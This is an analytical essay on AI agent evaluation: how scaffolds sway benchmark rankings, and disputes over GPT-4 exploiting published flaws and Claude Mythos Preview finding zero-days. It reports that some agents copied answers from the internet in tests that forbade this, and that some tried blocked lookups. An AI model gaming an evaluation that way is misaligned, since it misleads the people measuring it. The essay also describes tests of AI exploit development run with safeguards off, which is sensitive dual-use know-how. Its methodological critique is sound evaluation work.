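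The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce scientific results. The 95% intervals were wide, from 0.004 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The nine benchmarks include the airline tasks of τ-bench, so the grading error that Liu found there may have distorted that estimate.

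Adding tasks does little to fix disagreement between scaffolds. Let V be the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, W the variance of the interaction, and k the number of scaffolds. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

V / (V + W/k).

If V and W are equal, one scaffold can't give a reliability above 0.5, but four could reach 0.8. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, with the scaffolds they had, unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. Rankings of complete agents, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold, were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. A buyer choosing between two complete agents can therefore trust the leaderboard's order far more than someone choosing between the models inside them can.

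A scaffold that made every model equally more likely to succeed would leave the models' ranking and the inter-scaffold reliability unchanged, but it could still push several models' scores over a safety threshold. Hardy and colleagues also found scores less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, so even a reliability of 0.85 offers limited reassurance to an evaluator who has to apply a threshold.

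### Why some studies find large effects and others small ones

METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in results, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. By contrast, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that scaffolds caused 7.8 times as much variance as models. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the share of variance a factor explains depends heavily on what else varies.

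A scaffold can have a substantial effect even when scaffolds explain little of the variance. In Gringras's experiment, they explained only 0.5% of it, though one scaffold lowered safety by 7.3 points. Each response was scored as safe or unsafe, and about 74% were safe, so the variance of a single response is 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.19. The variance between the four conditions' averages is about 0.0009, or roughly 0.5% of that. Most of the rest comes from differences between questions and between models, and from chance.

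The choice of models matters just as much. Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately chose three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and ran them in scaffolds that ranged from a bare loop with no retries to one with self-checks and the ability to return to earlier states. On 100 programming tasks, the models differed by at most 5 points within any scaffold, while changing the scaffold moved each model by 8.5 to 13 points. Adding a fourth model that scored 30% in every scaffold would have cut the ratio of scaffold effects to model effects from 7.8 to about 0.09, even with the same scores for the original three. They acknowledge that the ratio is not universal. They also report six reversals in the ranking of models, but these involve scores a few points apart, each from only 200 runs, and chance could easily produce several of them.

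In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Across all the results, the model accounts for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the interaction for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, which makes it hard to distinguish a good model from a good scaffold. Bulut therefore looked at the 35 results in which every model appears in several scaffolds and every scaffold with several models. In this subset, the model accounts for 81% of the variance, the scaffold for 14% and the interaction for 5%.

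With only ten models and ten scaffolds, the interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39%. Even a 14% share would matter in practice. Bulut estimates that a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise a model's chance of solving a typical task from 50% to about 72%. The share looks small because the models differ even more than the scaffolds do.

Leaderboard data probably exaggerate the effect of scaffolds for other reasons. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that the same model's scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned a median of 15.6 points across different scaffolds. When teams submitted the same model and scaffold again later, the scores spanned a median of 5.4 points, which gives some idea of the noise. Teams also differ in how much work they put into their submissions, and the leaderboard does not record this.

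A scaffold's measured effect also depends on the scaffold it is compared with. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested two additions to a scaffold for office work, skill files and a component called "meta", separately and together. For the stronger models, either addition raised success from near zero to between 55% and 60%, and using both added little. Researchers may therefore find a huge effect when they compare a bare scaffold with a good one, but almost none when they compare two good ones. METR's comparison was between good scaffolds, since its own were already competent.

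This explanation has exceptions. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, though both are polished commercial products. Scores for the weaker GLM-5.1 varied by less than a point across scaffolds. Claude may have done worse in Codex partly because Codex was built around OpenAI's models, but a company's own scaffold is not always the best one for its models. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that on all three of their task sets, GPT-6 Astra scored higher in at least one other scaffold than in Codex.

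A finding of little difference therefore applies to the models, scaffolds and tasks in the study. It is good evidence about a new model only if that model handles tools and errors much as the studied models do, which an evaluator can't know without trying a second scaffold. Scaffolds can also differ in token use even when their scores are similar. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in PI and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, a difference that would matter to an attacker with a limited budget.

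### Proposals for disclosing the scaffold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every agent benchmark result to come with a "Harness Card", a standard description of the scaffold. It would list the tools and their error messages, the step and token limits, how the scaffold shortens long contexts, when it retries, how it checks answers, what it logs and which actions need permission. For comparisons between models, they accept either a single fixed scaffold or a factorial design with at least two models and two scaffolds.

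Using a single fixed scaffold requires fewer runs, but it can favour some models. With PI as the scaffold, GPT-6 Astra would score 30 points higher than Claude Opus 5, while with OpenHands, Claude would score slightly higher. The two-by-two design would reveal this difference if the evaluator repeated each combination to account for chance.

Researchers also have to agree on what belongs to the scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026) keeps the tasks, model version, context window, time limit and random seeds the same, and runs each scaffold as released, with its own prompts, tool formats and retry rules. By that definition, the browser in Starace's baseline is part of the ReAct scaffold, and comparing that scaffold with the others is a valid way to measure the effect of the whole package. The browser is a confound only when someone credits the gain to planning or to multiple roles.

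A card listing the tools would have shown readers the difference in Starace's experiment. It would probably not have revealed the missing answer options in Gringras's, because someone describing map-reduce would mention that the scaffold splits up questions but not what got lost. Gringras found the problem by logging what each call received. Evaluators should therefore publish some complete prompts from every stage of the scaffold along with the card.

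## The 2024 claim that agents could exploit published software flaws

In April 2024, four researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that a simple agent built on GPT-4 could exploit most of a set of known flaws in real software. The agent could search the web and the researchers did not publish its logs, so outsiders could not tell whether it had worked out each attack or copied one it found online.

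### Fifteen flaws and a 91-line agent

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested LLM agents on 15 flaws in open-source software. Fourteen came from CVE, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number and a short description, and one came from an academic paper. A "one-day" flaw is public but not yet fixed on the system under attack. The researchers ran the vulnerable software in isolation and checked by hand whether each attack had worked.

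The agent was a ReAct loop of 91 lines of code, with tools for browsing, running commands, editing files and searching the web. With the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts, and 40% of its attempts succeeded. Without the description, it exploited one flaw (7%), a difference far too large to be due to chance. GPT-3.5, eight open models and two vulnerability scanners exploited none, although the scanners could not run on several of the flaws.

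Fang and colleagues suggested that the other models' scores of zero might mean the ability had emerged with GPT-4. All ten models ran in the same framework, so the weaker ones could presumably search for exploits too, but this did not help them. They added, however, that these models seemed much worse at using tools. A model that can't operate a browser will fail whether it has to copy an exploit or write one.

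### Rohlf's objection

Later that month, the security researcher Chris Rohlf replied in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He reported finding public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most only a few lines long. The official entries in the US government's vulnerability database linked to them, and in many cases that link was the first search result. The Register, a technology news site, reported that the agent could also follow links in the CVE descriptions. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 had shown it could find and combine existing material, which is useful for automation, but not that it could work out an exploit.

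Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended. The agent exploited nine of them, so it can't have simply remembered those exploits from training. But the agent also had a search engine, which could supply whatever the training data lacked, so testing on newer flaws lost most of its value as a control.

Rohlf's evidence shows that the agent could have copied public exploits, but not that it did. The agent succeeded on 13 flaws, so it must have exploited at least two for which he had found no public exploit. He also tried the missing comparison by giving GPT-4 a flaw's description without search. GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. This is the right test, but he ran it on only one flaw, apparently without the agent's tools or its five attempts.

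Readers could have settled much of this without new runs by checking the logs to see whether the agent opened a page containing an exploit before it succeeded. Fang and colleagues did not publish their prompts, at OpenAI's request, but offered them to people who asked. Rohlf complained that nobody could verify the result without prompts, code or outputs. The Stack, a news site that covered his criticism, messaged the lead author and got no answer. Fang and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

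### What the description-removal arm shows

The description told the agent which flaw to attack, gave it something to search for, and gave it a way to reach the linked pages. Removing the description took away all three at once, much as Khoeurn and colleagues' agent lost its view of the table names when it lost its translator. The fall from 87% to 7% therefore shows that the agent needed the description or something the description led to. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. That may well be true, but their comparison doesn't show whether the agent worked out how to exploit the flaws or looked up how somebody else had done it.

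One result in the paper weakly supports Rohlf by suggesting that the agent needed an exploit from the web. Without descriptions, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in 5 of the 15 cases but exploited only one of the five. If the description only helped the agent find the flaw, the agent should have exploited more of the flaws it found by itself. The evidence is weak because the agent may have identified each flaw in only one of its five attempts. At a success rate of 40% per attempt, it would then exploit at most one of the five flaws about a third of the time.

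The effect of removing a flaw's description also depends on what the test accepts as a success. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group, tested agents using GPT-4o on 40 critical flaws in web applications and accepted any of eight kinds of attack. One agent, AutoGPT, did better over five attempts without the descriptions than with them. Its logs showed that it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one described.

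Agents given descriptions of the flaws succeeded much less often than in 2024. *CVE-Bench* reports a best result of 13% in its abstract but 25% in its results section, and *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists that result as 12.5%. The flaws, the model and the grading had all changed, so this drop is not evidence that search explained the earlier success.

### The arms that would have decided it

In the notation used earlier, Fang and colleagues measured μ(description and search), which was 87%, and μ(search), which was 7%. The contribution of search to the agent's success is

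μ(description and search) − μ(description),

and they did not measure the second term. The table sets out that arm and three others.

| Arm | If the agent was copying exploits | If it was working them out |
|---|---|---|
| Description, no search | A large drop, mostly on flaws with public exploits | About 87% |
| Search alone: a simple program looks up each flaw and runs the first exploit it finds | Close to the agent's score | Far below the agent's score |
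| Description and search, with known exploits blocked | A large drop | Little change |
| Description, no search, only flaws published after training | Low | High |

The last arm is the strictest, because neither the web nor the model's memory could contain the exploit. The arm that blocks known exploits but leaves search on is the hardest to run well, because copies and summaries spread to blogs and code repositories. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes pages that contain a test question and its answer from search results that reveal only the benchmark's name or some of the question's context. A filter that looks for complete exploits would miss partial leaks like the second kind.

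Evaluators therefore also need to check what the agent tried to look up. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find flaws in mobile apps, restricted network access in one condition and audited the successful runs. In 15 of those runs, the agent tried to look up public source code, but the restriction blocked every attempt.

Agents also look up answers when the test forbids it. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old logs at CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. In at least 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, the agent had solved the task with an answer or walkthrough from the internet. CAISI traced three of these cases to GPT-5 and one to o3. Copying could have been far more common in the test by Fang and colleagues, because their agent had search as an ordinary tool and most of the flaws in the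 test had an exploit one or two links away.

A known exploit can help an agent a great deal. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 45 tasks involving flaws in Linux and Windows. Every agent worked without web search and received a description of the flaw and its patch. In one condition, agents also received a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code solved 15 tasks without this code and 31 with it. Across all 11 combinations of agent and model, successes rose from 37 to 113 out of 495.

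These are different flaws and newer models, so the tripling can't be applied to GPT-4's 87%. But it does show that Rohlf's explanation could account for a large effect. The 15 tasks that Opus 4.6 solved without the code are weaker evidence about reasoning, because the flaws date from 2021 to 2025 and the model's training data may include public exploits for some of them.

### A follow-up with search blocked

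Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), who included several of the original researchers, came closest to answering Rohlf in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. They used 14 web flaws, all made public after GPT-4's training data ended, and checked by hand that their agents did not look the flaws up. They mainly tested a new team of agents that received no descriptions of the flaws, but they also reran the 2024 agent with descriptions for comparison.

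The team exploited 42% of the flaws in five attempts. The paper puts this within a factor of 1.8 of the older agent's score, so the older agent must have scored roughly 75%. If the ban on searching also covered the older agent, its result comes from the strictest arm in the table and would be strong evidence that GPT-4 could turn descriptions into exploits by itself. But the paper mentions the ban only when it describes the new team's tools, and it does not specify whether the older agent kept its search tool.

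### Reasoning and reachable capability

Without a control run that disables web search, evaluators can't attribute the 87% success rate to GPT-4's reasoning. The missing control matters much less for estimating an attacker's capability, because attackers have search engines and a test without search would underestimate what they could do.

The attacker question needs a different baseline, namely what the same person could do with a search engine and no agent. Daniel Kang, one of the original researchers, said in Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) that the agent did nothing an expert human couldn't do. Where the public exploit is a few lines long, many non-experts could probably use it too, and the agent's contribution would then be mostly cheap labour. Fang and colleagues estimated the agent's cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, against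 $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. The search-alone arm would have been a useful cost comparison as well, because a program that downloads and runs public exploits costs almost nothing.

Search helps less when an attacker moves quickly, since there may be no exploit to find yet. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) relays an account by Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, that his website was receiving probes for a flaw within about ten minutes of developers sharing a fix for discussion. A test without search is close to realistic for an attack at that speed.

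### Recently patched flaws in 2026

Anthropic ran such a test in 2026, described in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). It gave models the patches for recently fixed flaws and asked them to build exploits for the unpatched versions. The agents had a command line and a text editor but no internet access. Anthropic turned off the safeguards that normally make its public models refuse such work. The models included Claude Mythos Preview, which is better known for finding unreported flaws. The table counts the flaws for which a model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

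| Model | Firefox: crash (of 18) | Firefox: working exploit | Windows: crash (of 21) | Windows: full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

A crash shows that the model has found the flaw and can trigger it. The Firefox exploits only had to work against the browser's JavaScript engine, which is easier than attacking the whole browser. On Windows, the agent had to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. The eight Windows successes cost about $2,000 each in model use. A grader rebuilt every submission, ran it on a fresh machine and checked that it used the assigned flaw.

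The Windows test includes the strictest of the control arms missing in 2024. All 21 flaws date from January and February 2026, after the training data of every tested model ended, and the agents could not search the web, so neither the web nor memory can explain those eight exploits. In the Firefox test, Anthropic also withheld the bug reporter's demonstration and the developers' own test for the flaw, either of which could have revealed much of the answer. Anthropic does not state that the Firefox flaws came after the models' training, although Mozilla shipped the fixes in February and March 2026.

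The agents received the patch, which shows where the code changed and is often a better guide than a CVE description. Anthropic did not test agents without the patch, so we can't tell from the study how much the patch contributed to their success. The success rates also aren't comparable to GPT-4's 87%, because the targets were much harder.

More than one company's models have this ability. In *ExploitGym*, another 2026 benchmark, Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 120, again with safeguards off.

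Anthropic also did not test the agent with search on. This probably matters little on the day a patch comes out, but many systems stay unpatched for months, and others may publish exploits in that time. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that an agent able to find a published exploit would do considerably better, so eight of 21 is a lower bound on what an attacker with this model could achieve.

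## Claude Mythos Preview and the small models: was it the model or the system?

In Anthropic's tests of recently patched flaws, Claude Mythos Preview could see where the code had changed, but the claim that made it famous was about zero-days, flaws that nobody has reported yet. On 7 April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair important software first. Within days, the security company AISLE responded that small, cheap models could recognise some of the same flaws, and that the system around a model mattered more than the model.

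### Anthropic's search

Anthropic's scaffold was simple. The researchers put a program and its source code in a sealed-off container without internet access. They started Claude Code with Mythos Preview and, in a one-paragraph prompt, essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The agent read the code, ran the program to check its suspicions, and either wrote a report or concluded that there was no flaw. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers pointed each agent at a different file, starting with the files Claude had ranked most likely to contain flaws. A final agent judged whether each report was real and important.

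In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, about a thousand such runs turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let outsiders crash a machine, and several dozen other findings. The runs cost under $20,000 in total. The one that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Searching for unreported flaws rules out memory as an explanation, but it does not show how much of the result came from the model and how much from the file ranking, the tools or the thousand attempts. To show that, Anthropic would have had to give an older model the same thousand runs, and its account of the OpenBSD search includes no such comparison.

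### Small models and an isolated function

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, isolated the relevant code for two of the flaws that Anthropic had described. For the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, he gave eight models the vulnerable function, explained where its input came from and asked them to assess its security. Each model answered in a single call, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, an open model that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

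The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full public explanation. Kimi K2 recovered part of it, and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, labelled the code robust. Fort concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". He used "the system" to mean the parts that choose where to look, check the findings and discard the bad ones. He argued that a company with a good system could afford to run cheap models over everything.

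Fort acknowledged that the models had received the right function, often with hints, so their results were an upper bound on what they would find in an autonomous scan. He also said he had not tested them with tools or asked them to build working exploits, and he did not dispute that Mythos was highly capable. Some headlines were bolder, such as The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, although that article also noted that the replications did not cast doubt on the model's overall performance.

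### How much the prompt gave away

The FreeBSD kernel has roughly 35,000 source files, so anyone who gives a model the one function containing a flaw has already done nearly all of the searching. For OpenBSD, Fort also prompted the models to consider wraparound, the behaviour behind the flaw, in which a counter passes its maximum and starts again.

Fort replies that a well-designed scaffold narrows the context by itself. This is a fair defence of showing the model an isolated function, since a program can split every file into functions and present them one at a time. But the model then also sees thousands of harmless functions and has to avoid flagging them as vulnerable. The defence is weaker for the wraparound hint, because the scaffold would have to produce the right hint for the right function without knowing the answer. A hint belongs to the scaffold only if the scaffold can produce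 it for unseen code. Otherwise it resembles the matched exemplars in AlfWorld, which a person chose after recognising the type of task.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the code-scanning software vendor Semgrep, measured the effect of narrowing the code a model is given. Semgrep ran five models eight times each on the whole file containing each flaw, and again on the single function, with a plain request to find the vulnerability.

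Two other groups gave models the right file. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used an open-source coding agent. The model under test planned how to split the file into parts, and a separate agent then examined each part. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) ran three models three times on each of six flaws linked to Mythos. The models had tools for reading and searching the code but got no hints about the flaw.

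| What the model received | Test | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function with context or a hint | Fort, eight small models | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Function only | Semgrep, five models | 24 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Right file, split up by the model | Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Right file, split up by the model | Vidoc, GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Right file, with search tools | David and Gervais, three models | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
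| Right file | Semgrep, five models | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The rows differ in their models, prompts and standards for success, so the cleanest comparison is within Semgrep's test. Narrowing the prompt from the whole file to one function raised the number of successful runs on FreeBSD from 2 to 24, counting only runs in which the model explained at least part of how the flaw worked. Semgrep also gave partial credit for naming the right function, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did in all eight runs, but this shows very little when the prompt contains only one function.

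Kimi K2 shows the same pattern across studies. It found the FreeBSD flaw every time Fort gave it the function, but missed it all three times David and Gervais gave it the file. The two tests may have used different releases of the model.

Claude Opus 4.6's results are some of the best evidence for Fort's view that the system matters. The model found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs and in none of Semgrep's eight whole-file runs. If its true success rate were the same in both tests, a split this extreme would occur less than 1% of the time. The difference probably came from the set-up, such as whether the file was split, whether the agent could inspect other files, or how each company judged success. But people at Vidoc chose the file knowing that it contained a flaw. Vidoc also doesn't report how many false alarms came from the other parts, and the FreeBSD file alone had 42 parts.

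False alarms were the main problem in David and Gervais's test. The models submitted 53 candidate flaws in 54 attempts, and only six matched the flaw Anthropic had reported for that task. GPT-5.5 submitted five of the six. The other came from a model the paper calls Claude Opus 4.7, but the listed identifier matches an Opus 4 release from May 2025, so the model may have been much older. David and Gervais conclude that the public evidence does not yet separate the model's ability from the search process and the budget.

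### The patched function

Two days after Fort's post, an outsider, Chase Brower, reported that GPT-OSS-20b still flagged a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after the developers had fixed it. The fixed function is a negative control, because the correct answer is that the flaw is gone. Fort called this a fair test and ran six models three times each on both the vulnerable and fixed versions.

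| Model | Flawed version: flagged | Patched version: correctly called safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All six | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

Sensitivity is the share of flawed cases that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of safe cases that it correctly leaves alone. For the six models together,

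sensitivity = 18/18 = 100%

specificity = 6/18 ≈ 33%.

A program that printed "vulnerable" every time would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Three of the six models gave the same verdicts as that program on this function. Their answers on the original version described the actual error, which shows some understanding of the flaw, but they also described an error when there was none.

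Low specificity matters most in a large search. Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions and ten of them are flawed. A detector with the figures above would flag all ten, but it would also flag two-thirds of the 9,990 safe functions, producing 6,660 false alarms. Only one flag in 667 would be correct. Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to about 100, and one flag in eleven would be correct.

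The true specificity over a whole codebase is probably better than 33%, because a patched function still looks much like the flawed one, while many ordinary functions contain nothing suspicious. Fort also thought that his prompt had nudged the models towards reporting something. All 18 runs used the same piece of safe code. GPT-OSS-120b passed all three of its runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate as low as 29%.

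Models can perform quite differently on other safe code. Fort's original post included a short program that appears to let a user tamper with a database query but discards the user's input. GPT-OSS-120b wrongly called it vulnerable, and few of the Anthropic models got it right. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 did get it right, although both had failed on the patched function every time. An evaluator therefore needs many negative controls of different kinds before quoting a specificity for any model.

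Fort took the false alarms as further evidence for his view, since such models need a system to filter their findings. That is plausible, but the test on the patched function shows only that a filter is necessary. It doesn't show whether a filter built from small models would be good enough.

Mythos was not in this test, so its specificity on the same function is unknown. Carlini and colleagues report no false positives so far in their search of FFmpeg, a video-processing library, where the agents could confirm a memory error by running the program with a checking tool. Any model in that scaffold could use the same tool, so the scaffold explains part of this result. The result was worse on curl, a data-transfer library that other AI tools had already searched. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that, of five issues Mythos had reported as confirmed, the maintainers judged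 one to be a real vulnerability of low severity, one an ordinary bug and three false alarms.

### AISLE's scanner

A week after the first post, Fort's *System Over Model* presented a simple scanner called nano-analyzer. For each file, one model call writes a briefing on what the code does, a second call looks for flaws, and several more calls review the findings and reject weak ones. The model can search the code for a word but can't run anything.

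Fort first tried the scanner on the 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the patch. Six models ran three times on each version. They detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the unpatched file (72% sensitivity) and did not report it in 17 of 18 runs on the patched file (94% specificity). This specificity is generous because a false alarm about anything else in the patched file did not count.

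Three of the models had also been tested earlier on the isolated function, where they were right in all nine runs on the flawed version and five of nine on the patched one. With the scanner, they were right in six of nine runs on the flawed version and eight of nine on the patched one. The total is 14 correct out of 18 both times. The filter may have made these models more cautious without making them better at telling flawed code from safe code. But with the scanner they had to search a whole file, which is harder, so the equal total could be an improvement. Running the scanner on the isolated function would help settle this.

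Fort chose the file, so this was not an end-to-end rediscovery of the flaw Anthropic found. He argues that the choice makes no difference, because the scanner treats each file separately and would give the same result in a scan of the whole directory. That is right about detection, but in a full scan a reviewer would have to notice the finding among all the others.

Fort's end-to-end test was a scan of the entire FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. It took ten hours and left hundreds of findings after filtering. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and reported several unfixed bugs. A maintainer confirmed one, and FreeBSD's security team was investigating another that was about 26 years old. All of Fort's experiments with the scanner cost under $100. This is good evidence that a cheap model can help find new flaws in a large codebase.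 But Fort used unnamed coding assistants for the final review, so a stronger model may have done some of the filtering.

*System Over Model, Tested*, by the independent researcher clearbluejar, reported less favorable results. It ran the scanner with two open models on the roughly 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw, and neither run reported the flaw. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner marked 30 findings as valid, but only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the FreeBSD flaw. When clearbluejar scanned the right file again, Gemma detected the flaw in all 17 runs, so the first miss was bad luck. The false alarms were a more persistent problem. Adding a step in which the model checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code cut the 30 findings to five. The FreeBSD flaw, which clearbluejar supplied separately, also passed this filter in all five trials. Since clearbluejar designed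 the filter after reading the 30 findings, it still needs to be tested on new files.

AISLE followed up with a larger benchmark, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten small models on 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had discovered. The best model found 65 of them in four passes. In code written in C, the language of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels, the median model found only 31% of the flaws. The models received only files that contained a flaw, so the benchmark measures sensitivity but not specificity. It also favours scanners that work like AISLE's, because it excludes flaws that AISLE's system missed. *HoF-Bench* did not test any frontier model as a detector, so the results can't show how much a better model would add.

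Elaborate scaffolds can also reproduce individual Mythos findings. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes one that used the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro to find a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had first reported. The search took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39.

### Comparing models in the same scaffold

The strongest evidence that the model itself made a difference comes from exploit development. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 on 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, giving each model five attempts per flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of its 250 trials and Opus 4.6 in two. Anthropic also designed the test, which left out some of the browser's defences.

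Unequal spending can't plausibly explain this gap. Anthropic had indicated that Mythos would cost about five times as much as an Opus model. If Opus 4.6 had made five times as many attempts at the same success rate, it would have produced about ten exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic had been most concerned about the ability to develop exploits, more than the ability to find flaws. Fort's tests did not address exploit development, since he only asked the models to reason about exploits.

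The advantage in finding flaws is harder to measure. In another test, Anthropic ran each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-step scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest steps, against roughly 250 to 275 for Opus 4.6. It also took full control of a program's execution ten times, which Opus 4.6 never did. Budget could still explain the gap in lesser crashes, which is a little over twofold, because the same money would have paid for about five runs of Opus 4.6 from each starting point.

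The security company XBOW had early access to Mythos Preview and ran several models in its own scaffold. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, reports that Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws in websites than Opus 4.6 when each could take 80 actions. If Opus had missed 50 flaws, Mythos would have missed 29. With access to the source code, the reduction was 55%. But Mythos was no longer the best when Ziegler compared the models at equal estimated cost. XBOW's testers also found that Mythos rejected false alarms better than many earlier models but sometimes rejected real flaws as well, a trade-off that a single detection rate would not show.

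The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no security product to sell, compares models at stated token budgets in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, it completed an average of 22 of 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders. The test measures how well an agent carries out a long attack, so it is weak evidence of how well the agent would find unknown flaws in a large codebase.

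Scaffolds also affect results when the model is fixed. Jang and colleagues ran the same Claude model, with the same prompt, tools and budget, in Claude Code and in OpenCode. It solved 31 of 70 exploit tasks in Claude Code and 20 in OpenCode, a gap that chance would produce about 3.5% of the time. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many missing permission checks with its best scaffold as with its worst.

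Semgrep also tested Mythos, but could only run it inside Anthropic's own security product. Mythos found 20 of 144 real flaws, fewer than most of the other models. Semgrep acknowledges that this result measures the model and the product together. Semgrep also judged Mythos's findings by a different method from the one it used for the other models, and Anthropic's product was scanning for many other kinds of flaw at the same time.

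Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). It attributed some of the disagreement to comparisons that used an early version of the model, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the much stronger version released in April.

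Epoch AI was less sure how much the model itself contributed to finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150, according to LWN's news item *Firefox*. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

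### Commercial interests

Nearly everyone who published a test had something to sell. Anthropic sells access to its models and gains from a reputation for unmatched ability. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding Mythos back until it had enough computing capacity, which would be a commercial reason for a restriction the company attributed to safety concerns. The organisations that praised Mythos after using it had received free credits from Anthropic.

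AISLE sells a system that works with many models, so the conclusion that the system matters most also helps it sell its product. Vidoc and XBOW also sell systems built around models, and clearbluejar advertises a course on building them. Semgrep has a commercial interest in its finding that existing models do poorly without help, because it sells such help, although it kept its own product out of its main tables.

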